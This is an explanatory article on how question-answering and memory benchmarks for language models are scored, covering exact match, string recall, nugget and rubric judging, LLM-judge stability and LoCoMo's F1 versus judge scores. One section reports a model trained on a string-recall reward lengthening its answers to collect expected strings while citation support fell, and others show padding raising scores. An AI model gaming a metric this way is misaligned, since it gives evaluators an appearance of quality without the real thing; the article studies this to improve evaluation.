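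Hassan, Akbulut and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints*, gave up on exact matching for these reasons. They asked five models 100 questions about a company's 109-page research report and, before running any model, gave each question a marking rule that fitted its type of answer. Years and counts had to be exactly right, while percentages and ratios could be slightly off. For names and keywords, the program checked a list of accepted forms. When the report didn't contain the answer, the model was marked correct only if it stated that the information was missing.

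The best model, Trendyol-LLM-8B-T1, got 75% of the questions right, ten points more than the runner-up, Qwen2.5-7B. Trendyol's answers averaged 207 characters and Qwen's 44, so exact match would probably have penalised the better model more. Hassan and colleagues tested their rules on the expected answers, which shows that the rules accept what they should. They don't report testing the rules on wrong answers, which they would need to do to find false acceptances.

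Hebrew joins words such as "in" and "the" to the front of the next word, so a program can't remove articles by deleting separate words. *HeQ* (2025), a Hebrew reading benchmark, describes how a small change in a word's ending can drop an exact-match score from full to zero without changing the meaning. Arabic has the same problem with endings, and *ArabicaQA* (Abdallah, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2024) describes two more: writers often leave out the marks above and below letters, and dialects differ. Chinese has no spaces between words, so splitting at spaces can turn a whole sentence into one token. *Rank4Gen* therefore computes F1 for Chinese answers by counting matching characters instead of words.

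Some evaluators keep exact match but change how they clean up answers before comparing them. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a contest on everyday knowledge in different cultures, reduces Arabic words to their basic forms and removes accents in Spanish, French and Greek. Removing accents can change a word's meaning, as when "papá" (dad) becomes "papa" (potato). The organisers decided against scoring by similarity of meaning, because "croissant" is similar to "cake" or "bread" but may be the wrong answer to a question about breakfast in a particular country.

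### What a paper needs to report

With this many variants in use, the name of a score isn't enough to reproduce it. For example, *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), which tests a question-answering system for a scientific facility, counts a response as an "exact match" if it contains the reference answer anywhere. An LLM judge determines the paper's "containment accuracy".

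*The Alignment Paradox* shows how much can depend on such details. It reports that Mistral-7B's accuracy on 22,267 questions fell from 52.3% before instruction training to 41.6% after. But its breakdown of the same questions by benchmark, labelled "Exact Match", works out to a rise from 35.8% to 47.6%. The two sets of figures can't come from the same answers and the same scoring rule.

To make a score reproducible, a paper has to state:

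- which part of the response the program scores, how it finds that part, and what happens if it finds nothing;
- the clean-up steps in order, for each language;
- where the reference answers and aliases come from, with the date of the download, because Wikidata changes;
- whether matching is one-way or two-way, and by characters or whole words;
- any tolerance for numbers, and how the program treats dates and units. Yuan and colleagues, for example, look for "500 km" or "500 kilometers" and don't accept "500" alone;
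- whether empty responses and refusals count as wrong or drop out of the total. One model in *Beyond Math and Code* refused 26,868 of 40,964 questions, so leaving refusals out would have changed its accuracy enormously.

Publishing the raw responses lets other people apply a different rule, as Verma did with three extraction rules. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026), a study of how search results change a model's answers, released 5,200 raw answers. It labels them "EM-match" and "EM-nonmatch" instead of correct and wrong, because a long answer can contain the reference and still fail exact match. But the release replaces the questions and aliases with hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. To rescore the answers, other people have to get the questions and aliases from the original benchmarks and use the hashes to check that they have the same versions.

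## Long answers: counting several required facts

Containment gives a response full credit or none, which suits a question with a single answer. Some questions need several facts. If someone asks who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida, without naming a year, a good answer covers more than one election. Evaluators usually score such an answer by running one containment check for each expected answer and reporting the share that succeed:

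$$\text{string recall}=\frac{\text{expected strings found in the response}}{\text{expected strings}}$$

This score is called "EM recall" or "STR-EM" in papers. "EM" stands for "exact match", although the test checks whether the response contains each string. A benchmark's score is the average over its questions.

### Ambiguous questions, lists and citations

Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) used string recall in *ASQA*, a benchmark of 6,316 ambiguous questions. They started from an earlier collection in which annotators had split ambiguous questions from Natural Questions into separate readings, each with its own short answer. Trained writers then wrote a paragraph of about 65 words for each question, covering every reading and explaining how the answers relate. The average question has 3.4 different short answers, according to *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions,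 Answers, and Revisions* (2023).

Each question in *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022) has at least five answers, and the average is 13. One example is "Who is or was a member of the Australian Army?" Because models answer with a list of separate items, a program can also compute precision, the share of the listed items that are correct. It can't do this for a paragraph, which has no clear boundaries between answers.

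*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) includes both benchmarks in ALCE. A model reads passages from a search program, writes an answer and cites the passages that support it. The scoring program cuts the response at the first line break, cleans it roughly as SQuAD does and looks for each expected string.

For QAMPARI, Gao and colleagues changed the recall formula, because people who ask such a question often want only a few examples. With $h$ correct items in the response and $t$ answers on the benchmark's list, they use

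$$\text{recall-5}=\frac{\min(h,5)}{\min(t,5)}$$

A response that includes five of the 13 members on a list therefore scores 100% instead of 38%. *FineRef* (2026), a training method for answers with citations, still uses ALCE's string recall as its measure of correctness.

### The St. Petersburg question

The mayoral question is a real ASQA item with three readings. Stelmakh and colleagues print the answer of a T5 model given retrieved Wikipedia passages. The model wrote that Rick Kriseman won the 2016 election and Rick Baker won in 2017, but ended by writing that Kriseman defeated Baker in the 2017 general election.

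| Reading | Expected string | Found? | What the model wrote about that election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who won in 2017? | Kriseman, or Rick Kriseman | yes | Baker won, and then Kriseman defeated Baker |
| Who won in 2013? | Kriseman, or Rick Kriseman | yes | nothing |
| Who won in 2009? | Foster, or Bill Foster | no | nothing |

The string recall is 2/3. There was no election in 2016, and Kriseman won in 2017. A human grader might give credit for one reading, because the last sentence is right, or for none, because the model contradicted itself. The credit for 2013 is a false acceptance either way, because the model wrote the matching name in connection with other years.

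### Four kinds of error

The St. Petersburg score is too high because string recall doesn't check which reading a string answers. A score can also be too high when every name in the response is right. ASQA has a question about whom the "mother of dragons", a character in the *Game of Thrones* stories, was married to. Its four readings are about her first husband, her second husband, the Dothraki leader and the Ghiscari noble, but the only two names among the answers are Khal Drogo and Hizdahr zo Loraq. A response that names both men but puts the marriages in the wrong order scores 4/4.

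String recall also counts a required fact as present when the answer denies it. If the T5 model had added the false sentence "Bill Foster did not win in 2009", its string recall would have risen from 2/3 to 3/3.

As with a single reference answer, a correct answer loses credit if it is written differently from the expected string. When several facts are required, one such difference can lose several points. One ASQA question asks when "under God" was added to the US Pledge of Allegiance. The dataset lists five interpretations of the question, and "June 14, 1954" is the expected string for two of them. A response that gives this date only as "14 June 1954" misses both and loses two-fifths of the score.

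The last weakness is that adding text to a response can raise its score but never lower it. TREC's assessors marked a response wrong if it listed several names, but string recall has no such rule. Gao and colleagues tested this on ASQA by submitting the top-ranked Wikipedia passage, about 100 words long, as the response. It scored 35.1, while ChatGPT scored 40.4 after reading five passages and writing about 40 words. In their search results, the top five passages together contain 56.8% of the expected strings, so pasting all five would beat the best GPT-4 result in their comparison, 44.4. Pasting the top 100 passages would score 78.4.

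Gao and colleagues point out that the pasted passage gets a low fluency score in ALCE. It scored 20.8, compared with 66.6 for ChatGPT, largely because it is much longer than a human answer. People who look only at the string count would miss this.

QAMPARI penalizes wrong items more directly, by lowering precision. Suppose a question has 13 listed answers. A response that gives only five correct names has 100% recall-5 and 100% precision. Adding 15 wrong names leaves recall-5 at 100% but lowers precision to 25%.

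QAMPARI's lists are incomplete, though, so it counts some correct answers as wrong, which lowers precision. One of its developers spent 12 minutes on each of 200 test questions looking for more correct answers, and found new ones for 70% of the questions, adding 3.13 per question on average. With the longer lists, every model's precision rose, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

### How the count compares with human judgment

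Stelmakh and colleagues compared six sets of answers to 45 ASQA questions without knowing who or what had written each one. They counted how many readings of the question a user could correctly answer from the text, and chose the better answer in each pair. The preference score below is the share of comparisons an answer won, counting a tie as half. String recall comes from the larger development set (200 questions for the first group of human writers).

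| Source of the answer | Average words | String recall | Readings answered, by human count | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top passage from a search program | 197 | 45.0 | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| T5 without passages | 63 | 10.3 | 8.4 | 21.1 |
| T5 with one passage | 63 | 33.6 | 25.7 | 41.1 |
| T5 with five passages | 72 | 41.0 | 28.0 | 36.7 |
| People given only the question | 74 | 51.8 | 52.7 | 74.4 |
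| People given the readings and their answers | 65 | 98.4 | 94.3 | 88.9 |

The paper doesn't give a correlation between string recall and the human scores, but a rough calculation from its six rows of averages gives about 0.99 with the number of readings answered and 0.90 with preference. With so few rows, much of this correlation comes from the wide gap between T5 without passages and the best human writers, so it shows that string recall can separate very bad answers from very good ones.

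String recall does worse on the systems in between. The raw passage scored 11.4 points higher on it than T5 with one passage, but the judges did not prefer the passage. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the passage's lead to its length. For the three systems that used Wikipedia passages, string recall was also 8 to 13 points higher than the share of readings that people judged to be answered, whereas for the human writers the two were within about four points. We would expect this gap if models often include a string without answering the reading it belongs to, though part of it may come from the different sets of questions.

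Stelmakh and colleagues preferred a second score, Disambig-F1. A question-answering model trained on SQuAD uses the long response as its passage and answers each reading of the question. A program then compares these short answers with the expected ones by token F1. Naming Kriseman is not enough, because the model has to identify him as the winner in 2013. Disambig-F1 correlated at 0.99 with the human count, but its absolute scores were far too low. Human answers that contained 98.4% of the expected strings scored 77.4. Gao and colleagues left Disambig-F1 out of ALCE because they found it less stable than string matching.

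ALCE's human evaluation doesn't show whether its string count is accurate. Paid workers rated how helpful the responses were and checked the citations. On ASQA, all three systems they rated scored between 3.7 and 3.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, although string recall ranged from 31.9 to 40.4. The strong agreement with human judgments that Gao and colleagues report is for the citation scores, not the string count.

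### String recall as a training reward

Developers can also use the count to train a model, and then its weaknesses affect what the model learns to write. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*. They trained the small model LLaMA-2-7B with three rewards, one for correct content and two for citations. On ASQA, the content reward for a response with $h$ of the $t$ expected strings is

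$$R=w\,h-w\,(t-h)$$

with $w=0.2$. The St. Petersburg response, with two strings out of three, would earn $0.4-0.2=0.2$. Adding the false sentence about Bill Foster would raise the reward to 0.6.

On QAMPARI, the formula is

$$R=w\,h-w\,\max(\min(t,5)-h,\;0)$$

The cap at five removes the penalty for missing answers once the response has five correct ones. It doesn't limit the first term, so a sixth correct name still adds 0.2. With 13 answers on the list, five correct names score 1.0 and eight score 1.6. Neither formula subtracts anything for a wrong name, so a guess can raise this reward but never lower it. The two citation rewards discourage guessing by penalising claims that the cited passages don't support.

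To train the model, Huang and colleagues had it write several versions of each next sentence, kept the versions with the highest total reward and then trained it on the finished responses. They also ran this procedure with the content reward alone.

| Benchmark | Rewards | Recall | Precision of the list | Length in tokens | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | all three | 40.24 | n/a | 51.3 | 77.65 |
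| ASQA | content only | 41.29 | n/a | 56.3 | 49.51 |
| QAMPARI | all three | 17.48 | 20.67 | 11.2 | 20.62 |
| QAMPARI | content only | 23.12 | 18.13 | 15.3 | 15.99 |

Citation recall is the share of statements that the cited passages support. On QAMPARI, the content reward alone made responses 36% longer, raised recall by 5.6 points and lowered precision by 2.5 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model lengthened its responses to include more of the expected answers.

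The ASQA figures are weaker evidence for that explanation. Responses grew by 10%, but a model trained only on the citation rewards wrote responses almost as long (55.9 tokens). The clearer loss on ASQA is in citations, where the share of supported statements fell by 28 points while string recall rose by one point.

The model also did not start just listing names. Its precision on QAMPARI was 16.42 before this stage of training, and even the content reward alone raised it slightly. But nobody checked by hand whether the extra strings answered the questions.

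### Nuggets: checking each fact by its meaning

TREC's 2003 question-answering track scored long answers by meaning, well before language models could do the marking. For each question, NIST's assessors listed "nuggets", which are facts whose presence in a response an assessor can judge yes or no. They marked a nugget as "vital" if a good answer had to include it, and as "okay" if it was merely acceptable. They then read each response and ticked off the nuggets it contained, even if it used none of the same words.

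This takes a lot of time. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, report that writing nuggets took a NIST assessor about two and a half hours per topic. They built a program called AutoNuggetizer to do the work for TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search a collection and write an answer of up to 400 words. The program uses OpenAI's GPT-4o in three steps:

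1. GPT-4o reads the relevant passages and builds a list of up to 30 nuggets, each at most 12 words long.
2. It labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps the top 20.
3. It reads a system's response and labels each nugget "support", "partial support" or "not support".

The main score is the fraction of vital nuggets that are fully supported. It has the same form as string recall, with a judge in place of the string search.

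The choice of nuggets can matter as much as the marking. For a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade, Pradeep and colleagues print five sample nuggets from each of two lists, with the marks for one response. In the sample from the automatic list, four nuggets were vital and GPT-4o found two of them in the response, so the score would be 0.5. In the sample from the list edited by an assessor, only one nugget was vital and the assessor found it, so the score would be 1.0.

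Differences like this largely cancel out over many topics. On 45 sets of answers, the fully automatic ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.887 with the ranking from people marking answers against nuggets that people had edited, and 0.727 when people had written the nuggets from scratch. But within a single topic, the average tau between automatic and human rankings was only 0.36 to 0.54, depending on the method. Using the human-edited nuggets and automating only the marking raised the per-topic figure from 0.490 to 0.662. Pradeep and colleagues therefore recommend the automatic score for comparing systems but not for diagnosing individual answers.

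GPT-4o also graded more strictly than the assessors. With the same edited nuggets, it assigned "full support" in 27.2% of cases, while the assessors did so in 35.6%. Most of the difference was in cases that GPT-4o labeled "partial support", which the main score counts as zero.

AutoNuggetizer solves the paraphrase problem and, if GPT-4o judges accurately, the problem of a name attached to the wrong interpretation. But none of its three labels marks a fact as contradicted, so a response that denies a vital nugget scores the same as one that leaves it out. The score also ignores everything in the response that isn't a nugget. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) notes a general correlation between the vital score and answer length.

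TREC still uses the method. In 2025, the track used GPT-4.1 both to write the nuggets and to mark them, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026). The track ran again in 2026. A sister track, RAGTIME, makes padding harder by counting a nugget only if the response states it correctly and backs it with a citation, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026). RAGTIME also combines nugget coverage with the share of sentences that their citations support.

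### GAMUT: missing and contradicted facts

Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) of Meta distinguish omissions from falsehoods in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*. Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about an object in view, such as what a dish is and how to make it. Each question has a rubric, a list of checks that human annotators have verified. An LLM judge decides whether the response meets, partially meets, misses or contradicts each check.

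Let $M$, $P$, $S$ and $C$ be the number of checks with each verdict, in that order. The score is

$$s=\frac{M+\lambda P+\mu C}{M+P+S+|\mu|\,C}$$

with $\lambda=0.5$ and $\mu=-2$. A partly met check earns half a point. A contradicted check takes away two points and also counts as two checks in the denominator, so the score can fall as low as −1.

Suppose a question about jollof rice has five checks: the name of the dish, its West African origin, and its tomatoes, onions and peppers. A model answers that this is jollof rice from West Africa, and that the cook fries onions and leaves out tomatoes. It doesn't mention peppers. Three checks are met, one is missing and one is contradicted, so

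$$s=\frac{3-2}{3+1+2}=\frac{1}{6}$$

A string count finds "jollof rice", "West Africa", "onions" and "tomatoes", and gives 4/5. If the answer had left out tomatoes, the string count would have dropped to 3/5, while the GAMUT score would have risen to 3/5.

The size of the penalty is a choice. With $\mu=-1$, the first response would score 2/5 instead of 1/6. There is little evidence about which value matches human opinion. In *Judge Like Human Examiners*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) score coverage and contradiction separately and compare each score with a ranking of responses on ten tasks. Coverage followed the ranking more closely on seven. But GPT-4o produced the rankings, so the result reflects a language model's preferences.

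In the full GAMUT score, checks fall into three tiers of importance, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If all of a question's checks are in one tier, as in the example, that tier's score is the final score. The weights prevent a response from making up for a missing essential fact with extra background detail.

GAMUT also has a rule for open-ended lists. If a question asks for dishes that use some ingredient and the rubric lists seven, one essential check might require any two of them, and seven less important checks might each give credit for naming one dish. A dish that isn't on the list doesn't affect the score. This avoids QAMPARI's problem with correct answers missing from the list, but it also lets a model add wrong dishes without losing points, unless one of them contradicts another check. Of the 14 models that Chen and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 58.7%.

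### The cost in repeatability

Unlike string recall, an LLM judge can score the same answer differently between runs, even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models each grade 15 essay answers three times at that setting. Claude Opus 4.6 gave identical scores each time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro did not.

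Narrow yes-or-no checks make the verdicts much steadier. Two studies of coding tasks had a judge mark the same checks five times. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), the judge gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of 510 checks. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), the verdict changed on 2% of checks written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. Longer rubrics are more likely to have at least one changed verdict. If verdicts vary independently, a response with 20 checks would have at least one change over five runs about 15% of the time at the SWE Atlas rate, 33% at the 2% rate and 85% at the 9% rate.

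A penalty for contradiction makes a change in the judge's verdict matter more. If the judge calls the tomato check "missing" on one run and "contradicted" on the next, the GAMUT score drops from 0.60 to 0.17. In a plain count of facts met, both verdicts are worth zero.

Averaging over many questions removes much of this noise, but not always enough to rank similar models. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, ran its judge ten times on samples of 200 responses. The confidence intervals were narrow compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking. Evaluators can take a majority vote over several runs, although *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that each extra vote helps less than the one before.

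Switching to another judge changes more verdicts than running the same one again. When three models marked the same 1,306 checks in SWE Atlas, their agreement after allowing for chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.74 and 0.84. Writing a new rubric also adds variation because it will include a different sample of requirements, as *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out. Evaluators can remove this variation by publishing a fixed rubric, as Meta has done for GAMUT. To reproduce a score, others also need the judge's exact version and settings, and they should still expect small differences.

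## The LoCoMo memory benchmark: when the score measures answer length

Token F1 usually falls as an answer gets longer, unlike string recall. On the LoCoMo benchmark, this effect is large enough to change which system looks best. Adyasha Maharana and colleagues introduced LoCoMo (Long-Context Memory) in 2024 to test whether a language model can answer questions about long conversations.

The benchmark has ten conversations, each between two speakers over many sessions. *Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 27 sessions, 588 turns and 199 questions per conversation. Some questions need a fact from one session, and others need facts from several sessions, reasoning about dates, or general knowledge. One question asks when Caroline went to the LGBTQ support group, and the reference answer is "7 May 2023". Evaluators usually exclude a fifth type, questions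 with a false premise, which leaves 1,540 questions.

Developers use LoCoMo to compare memory systems, programs that store earlier conversations and retrieve the relevant parts when someone asks a question. The original evaluation used token F1. *Synthius-Mem* (Gadzhiev and Kislov, 2026) reports that people scored 87.9 and GPT-4-turbo scored 32.1. The human score is close to the 86.8 that people got on SQuAD.

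### One model, three prompts

In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the score depends on the answering prompt. They gave GPT-4o-mini the whole conversation each time, with no memory system, and changed only that prompt.

| Answering prompt | Token F1 |
|---|---|
| From the paper on SimpleMem, a memory system | 18.7 |
| From the LoCoMo paper | 36.1 |
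| Asks for a terse answer | 52.9 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the whole 34-point spread to answer length. They don't report how many answers were correct under each prompt, so some of the spread could come from accuracy. But length alone can produce differences of this size, since a ten-word response that contains the correct one-word answer scores only 0.18.

The spread is also large compared with the differences between memory systems. Wu and colleagues ran 12 of these systems with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, and 11 scored between 27.5 and 42.9, a range of about 15 points. The models and set-ups differ, but changing only the answering prompt could plausibly raise a score more than switching to a better memory system.

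### What the examples score

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the reference "Sweden". The response "Sweden" scores 1.00, but they give "The country is Sweden" 0.40, or $2/(4+1)$, because they count "the" as one of its four words. SQuAD's clean-up deletes the article, which raises the score to $2/(3+1)=0.50$, still half that of the one-word answer.

The scores in other published examples also depend on the clean-up. The table compares the published scores with those SQuAD's rules would give. The "18 days" and "John" examples come from *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), and the 7 May examples come from Wu and colleagues.

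| Reference | Response | Correct? | Published F1 | F1 with SQuAD's clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | The country is Sweden | yes | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 18 days | The total duration was 18 days. | yes | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 7 May 2023 | Caroline went to the LGBTQ support group on May 7, 2023. | yes | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 7 May 2023 | May 7, 2023 | yes | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 7 May 2023 | 8 May 2023 | no | 0.67 | 0.67 |
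| John completed the project | Sarah completed the project | no | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The published scores for 7 May make sense only if the program counted the comma and the full stop as words. The sentence about Caroline then has 13 words and scores $2\cdot 3/(13+3)=0.38$. With either way of cleaning up the text, the wrong date scores higher than the correct sentence.

Shortening the answer doesn't help if the date is in another format. *RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the reference "16 March, 2023" and the response "Gina opened her online clothing store on 2023-03-16", and notes that the response's F1 is close to zero. With SQuAD's clean-up it is exactly zero, because deleting the hyphens turns the date into the single word "20230316". The bare date "2023-03-16" scores zero too. Replacing the hyphens with spaces would raise the sentence's score to 0.31 and the bare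 date's to 0.67, but the wrong answer "17 March 2023" also scores 0.67.

### How the rankings change

Jiang and colleagues ran six memory systems on LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini and scored the answers by token F1 and by an LLM judge, also GPT-4o-mini. They ran the judge with three prompts, adapted from the papers on three of the systems. All scores here are out of 100.

| System | Token F1 | Judge, MAGMA's prompt | Judge, Nemori's prompt | Judge, SimpleMem's prompt |
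|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemori | 50.2 | 60.2 | 78.1 | 64.9 |
| MAGMA | 46.7 | 67.0 | 74.1 | 66.5 |
| MemoryOS | 41.3 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 55.2 |
| SimpleMem | 26.8 | 29.4 | 29.8 | 28.9 |
| A-MEM | 11.6 | 48.0 | 51.2 | 48.2 |
| MemSkill | 8.2 | 22.1 | 22.0 | 12.7 |

SimpleMem beats A-MEM by 15 points on F1, but A-MEM leads by 19 to 21 points on the judge's score, depending on the prompt. SimpleMem's F1 is almost as high as its judge score, so its correct answers must be worded much like the references. A-MEM's judge score is more than four times its F1. Jiang and colleagues conclude that F1 penalises A-MEM for not repeating the reference word for word.

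A-MEM's F1 also varies a lot between studies. Dai and colleagues ran it with the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and got an F1 of 36.4, three times as high. Their judge score for A-MEM, 60.8, is much closer to the judge scores in the table. They kept the length limits that many LoCoMo evaluations put in the answering prompt, such as fewer than five words, which may explain much of the difference in F1. The two teams also used different retrieval settings, which could have changed the accuracy of the answers.

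Dai and colleagues compared A-MEM with their own system, RecMem, and four alternatives. Among the alternatives, full context gives the model the whole conversation, and simple retrieval gives it the passages most similar to the question.

| System | F1, GPT-4o-mini | Judge, GPT-4o-mini | F1, GPT-4.1-mini | Judge, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 42.3 | 76.4 | 50.7 | 84.8 |
| RecMem | 38.5 | 72.5 | 46.9 | 81.1 |
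| MemoryOS | 45.6 | 63.6 | 44.5 | 67.6 |
| A-MEM | 36.4 | 60.8 | 44.0 | 69.7 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 58.6 | 42.8 | 62.9 |
| Simple retrieval | 30.9 | 49.7 | 33.7 | 54.4 |

How much the choice of score affects the ranking can depend on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, F1 and the judge rank 5 of the 15 pairs of systems in opposite orders. RecMem comes fourth by F1 and second by the judge's score, which Dai and colleagues chose as their main measure. With GPT-4.1-mini, the two scores disagree only about the order of A-MEM and MemoryOS, which are half a point apart on F1.

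Part of the disagreement probably comes from the prompts. On LoCoMo, Dai and colleagues tested each rival memory system with its original answering prompt, so a difference in F1 between two systems could come from their memory or from the writing instructions in their prompts.

### The same answers under two scores

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) scores one set of answers both ways. The paper's system, Nous, stores a probability for each possible value of a fact about a person, such as their employer. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

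| Type of question | Questions | Token F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs one session | 841 | 44.66 | 63.50 |
| Needs several sessions | 282 | 23.48 | 55.32 |
| Reasoning about time | 321 | 51.10 | 58.57 |
| Needs outside knowledge | 96 | 10.54 | 62.50 |
| Average of the four types | | 32.45 | 59.97 |

The averages differ by 27.5 points, although the answers are identical. An earlier version of the paper mislabelled the judge's scores as "F1", as Singh himself points out. A reader who compared those scores with another system's real F1 would have credited Nous with a lead that came from the scoring method.

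The table's last row averages the question types with equal weight, although only 96 of the 1,540 questions need outside knowledge. If every question counts equally, the scores are 40.0 and 60.9, and the gap shrinks to 21 points.

The judge may also have been too lenient. On the questions that need outside knowledge, the text that Nous retrieved contained only 47.5% of the words in the reference answers, yet the judge accepted 62.5% of the responses. A model can answer some of these questions correctly from general knowledge, so this isn't proof of an error. But when Singh had the judge sort the same 96 responses into good answers and three kinds of failure, it rated only 40 as good, although it had marked 60 correct.

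A change to a system can raise one score and lower the other. Singh replaced Nous's method of updating its probabilities with a simpler rule that always keeps the latest value. On 385 questions from three conversations, the judge's score rose from 69.6 to 72.5, while token F1 fell from 36.8 to 36.3. Both differences are too small to give a clear reason to prefer one version.

### Shortening the answers before scoring

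Wu and colleagues kept token F1 but tried to remove the effect of length. They gave a language model each question and the system's answer, and asked for the shortest string that still answered the question accurately, without stock phrases or explanations. The prompt didn't include the reference answer, so the model couldn't copy its wording. They report the effect on six systems, shown here with their judge's scores.

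| System | F1 before | F1 after | Gain | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | 35.93 | 42.89 | 6.96 | 77.84 |
| MemoryOS | 35.72 | 37.36 | 1.64 | 64.35 |
| MemTree | 35.36 | 38.53 | 3.17 | 72.85 |
| Mem0 | 31.40 | 34.55 | 3.15 | 62.86 |
| LightMem | 29.88 | 34.70 | 4.82 | 66.62 |
| A-MEM | 26.90 | 27.62 | 0.72 | 52.21 |

Before the answers were shortened, the top three systems' F1 scores were within 0.6 points of each other. Afterwards, Zep led by 4.4 points, MemTree had overtaken MemoryOS, and LightMem had narrowly overtaken Mem0. The F1 ranking also moved closer to the judge's. The two had ordered 3 of the 15 pairs of systems differently, and after shortening they differed on one. Across all 12 systems in the study, they differed on 5 of 66 pairs.

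This is fairly good evidence that wordiness had distorted the F1 ranking. The gains are much smaller than the 34-point spread Chen and colleagues found, perhaps because these systems' prompts already asked for fairly short answers. Shortening also doesn't fix differences in format, such as "2023-03-16" versus "16 March 2023". Wu and colleagues don't report checking whether the model that shortened the answers changed their meaning.

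### Judge scores aren't comparable either

A judge's score depends on its instructions, and LoCoMo evaluators use different ones, so replacing F1 with a judge is not a simple fix. Wu and colleagues tell their judge to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer", which, taken literally, would include "Norway" when the gold answer is "Sweden".

The three prompts that Jiang and colleagues compared also set different standards:

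- MAGMA's prompt asks for a score between 0 and 1, so a partly correct answer earns part of the credit.
- Nemori's prompt allows only "correct" or "wrong", and tells the judge to be generous and accept an answer with the same meaning or topic.
- SimpleMem's prompt also gives all or nothing, but accepts dates that are one or two days off. The judge should therefore accept "8 May 2023" for "7 May 2023".

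Nemori scored 60.2 with MAGMA's prompt and 78.1 with its own. The 18-point difference is larger than the gap between most neighbouring systems in the table. A paper that compared one of these scores with rivals' scores from papers that used another prompt could easily rank the systems in the wrong order.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the judge's ranking is robust because four of the six systems kept the same place under all three prompts. But those systems' scores are mostly far apart. Nemori and MAGMA, whose scores are close, each came first under its own authors' prompt, and MAGMA led by 1.6 points under SimpleMem's. Jiang and two others who built MAGMA also worked on this comparison. Chen and colleagues warn that lenient prompts can reverse rankings on conversational questions, but they give no figures for the reversals. They use a strict judge throughout.

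Singh cites an audit by Penfield Labs, which found that a lenient judge often used on LoCoMo accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. The audit also found errors in about 6.4% of the reference answers, which affect both kinds of score.

A generous judge can still reject a correct answer. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user says they teach Pluto as a planet in their astronomy course, although it is officially a dwarf planet. Asked how the user categorises Pluto, the model answered "a planet", which matches the reference. The judge marked it wrong because Pluto is officially a dwarf planet.

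For these reasons, Wu and colleagues treat the judge as a secondary measure. Singh compares systems mainly by token F1, partly because the published results he compares with use it. F1 is at least repeatable, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better measure of memory. The section on regrading studies covers whether judges agree with people on factual questions.

Some papers compare accuracy with token F1. Gadzhiev and Kislov report that their system, Synthius-Mem, exceeds human performance on LoCoMo because its accuracy is 94.37% and people scored 87.9. But the human figure is token F1, and a person who answered every question correctly in their own words would score below 100 on that measure. The two numbers therefore don't show that the system remembers better than people do.

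### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of memory systems should change only the memory system, keeping the answering model, questions, averaging method and scoring the same. Scores taken from a rival's paper rarely meet these conditions. Singh, for example, compares Nous, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with published scores for systems that used GPT-4o-mini, so he calls the comparison indicative.

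The answering prompt also needs to be the same across systems, including any limit on answer length. This is hard because some systems retrieve several kinds of memory, which have to be explained to the model. On a second benchmark, LongMemEval-S, Dai and colleagues removed the length limits and used a shared prompt for all systems, adding a short description of the different memories for RecMem and MemoryOS. That seems a reasonable compromise, although a developer might object that their system works best with their own prompt.

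Comparing a memory system with full context, using the same answering prompt, shows whether the system helps at all. LoCoMo's conversations are short enough to fit into a current model's prompt, and in tests by Dai and colleagues, full context got a higher judge score than any memory system. A memory system may still be worth using because it can use fewer tokens. With GPT-4o-mini, RecMem used about 2,700 tokens per question and full context about 31,500, though RecMem also used about 202,000 tokens per conversation to build its memory.

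Evaluators can save the systems' answers and score the same text with both F1 and a language model judge, reporting how they cleaned up the text for F1 and publishing the judge's prompt. If the two scores rank the systems differently, trying a second judge prompt and checking the disputed answers by hand can help show why.

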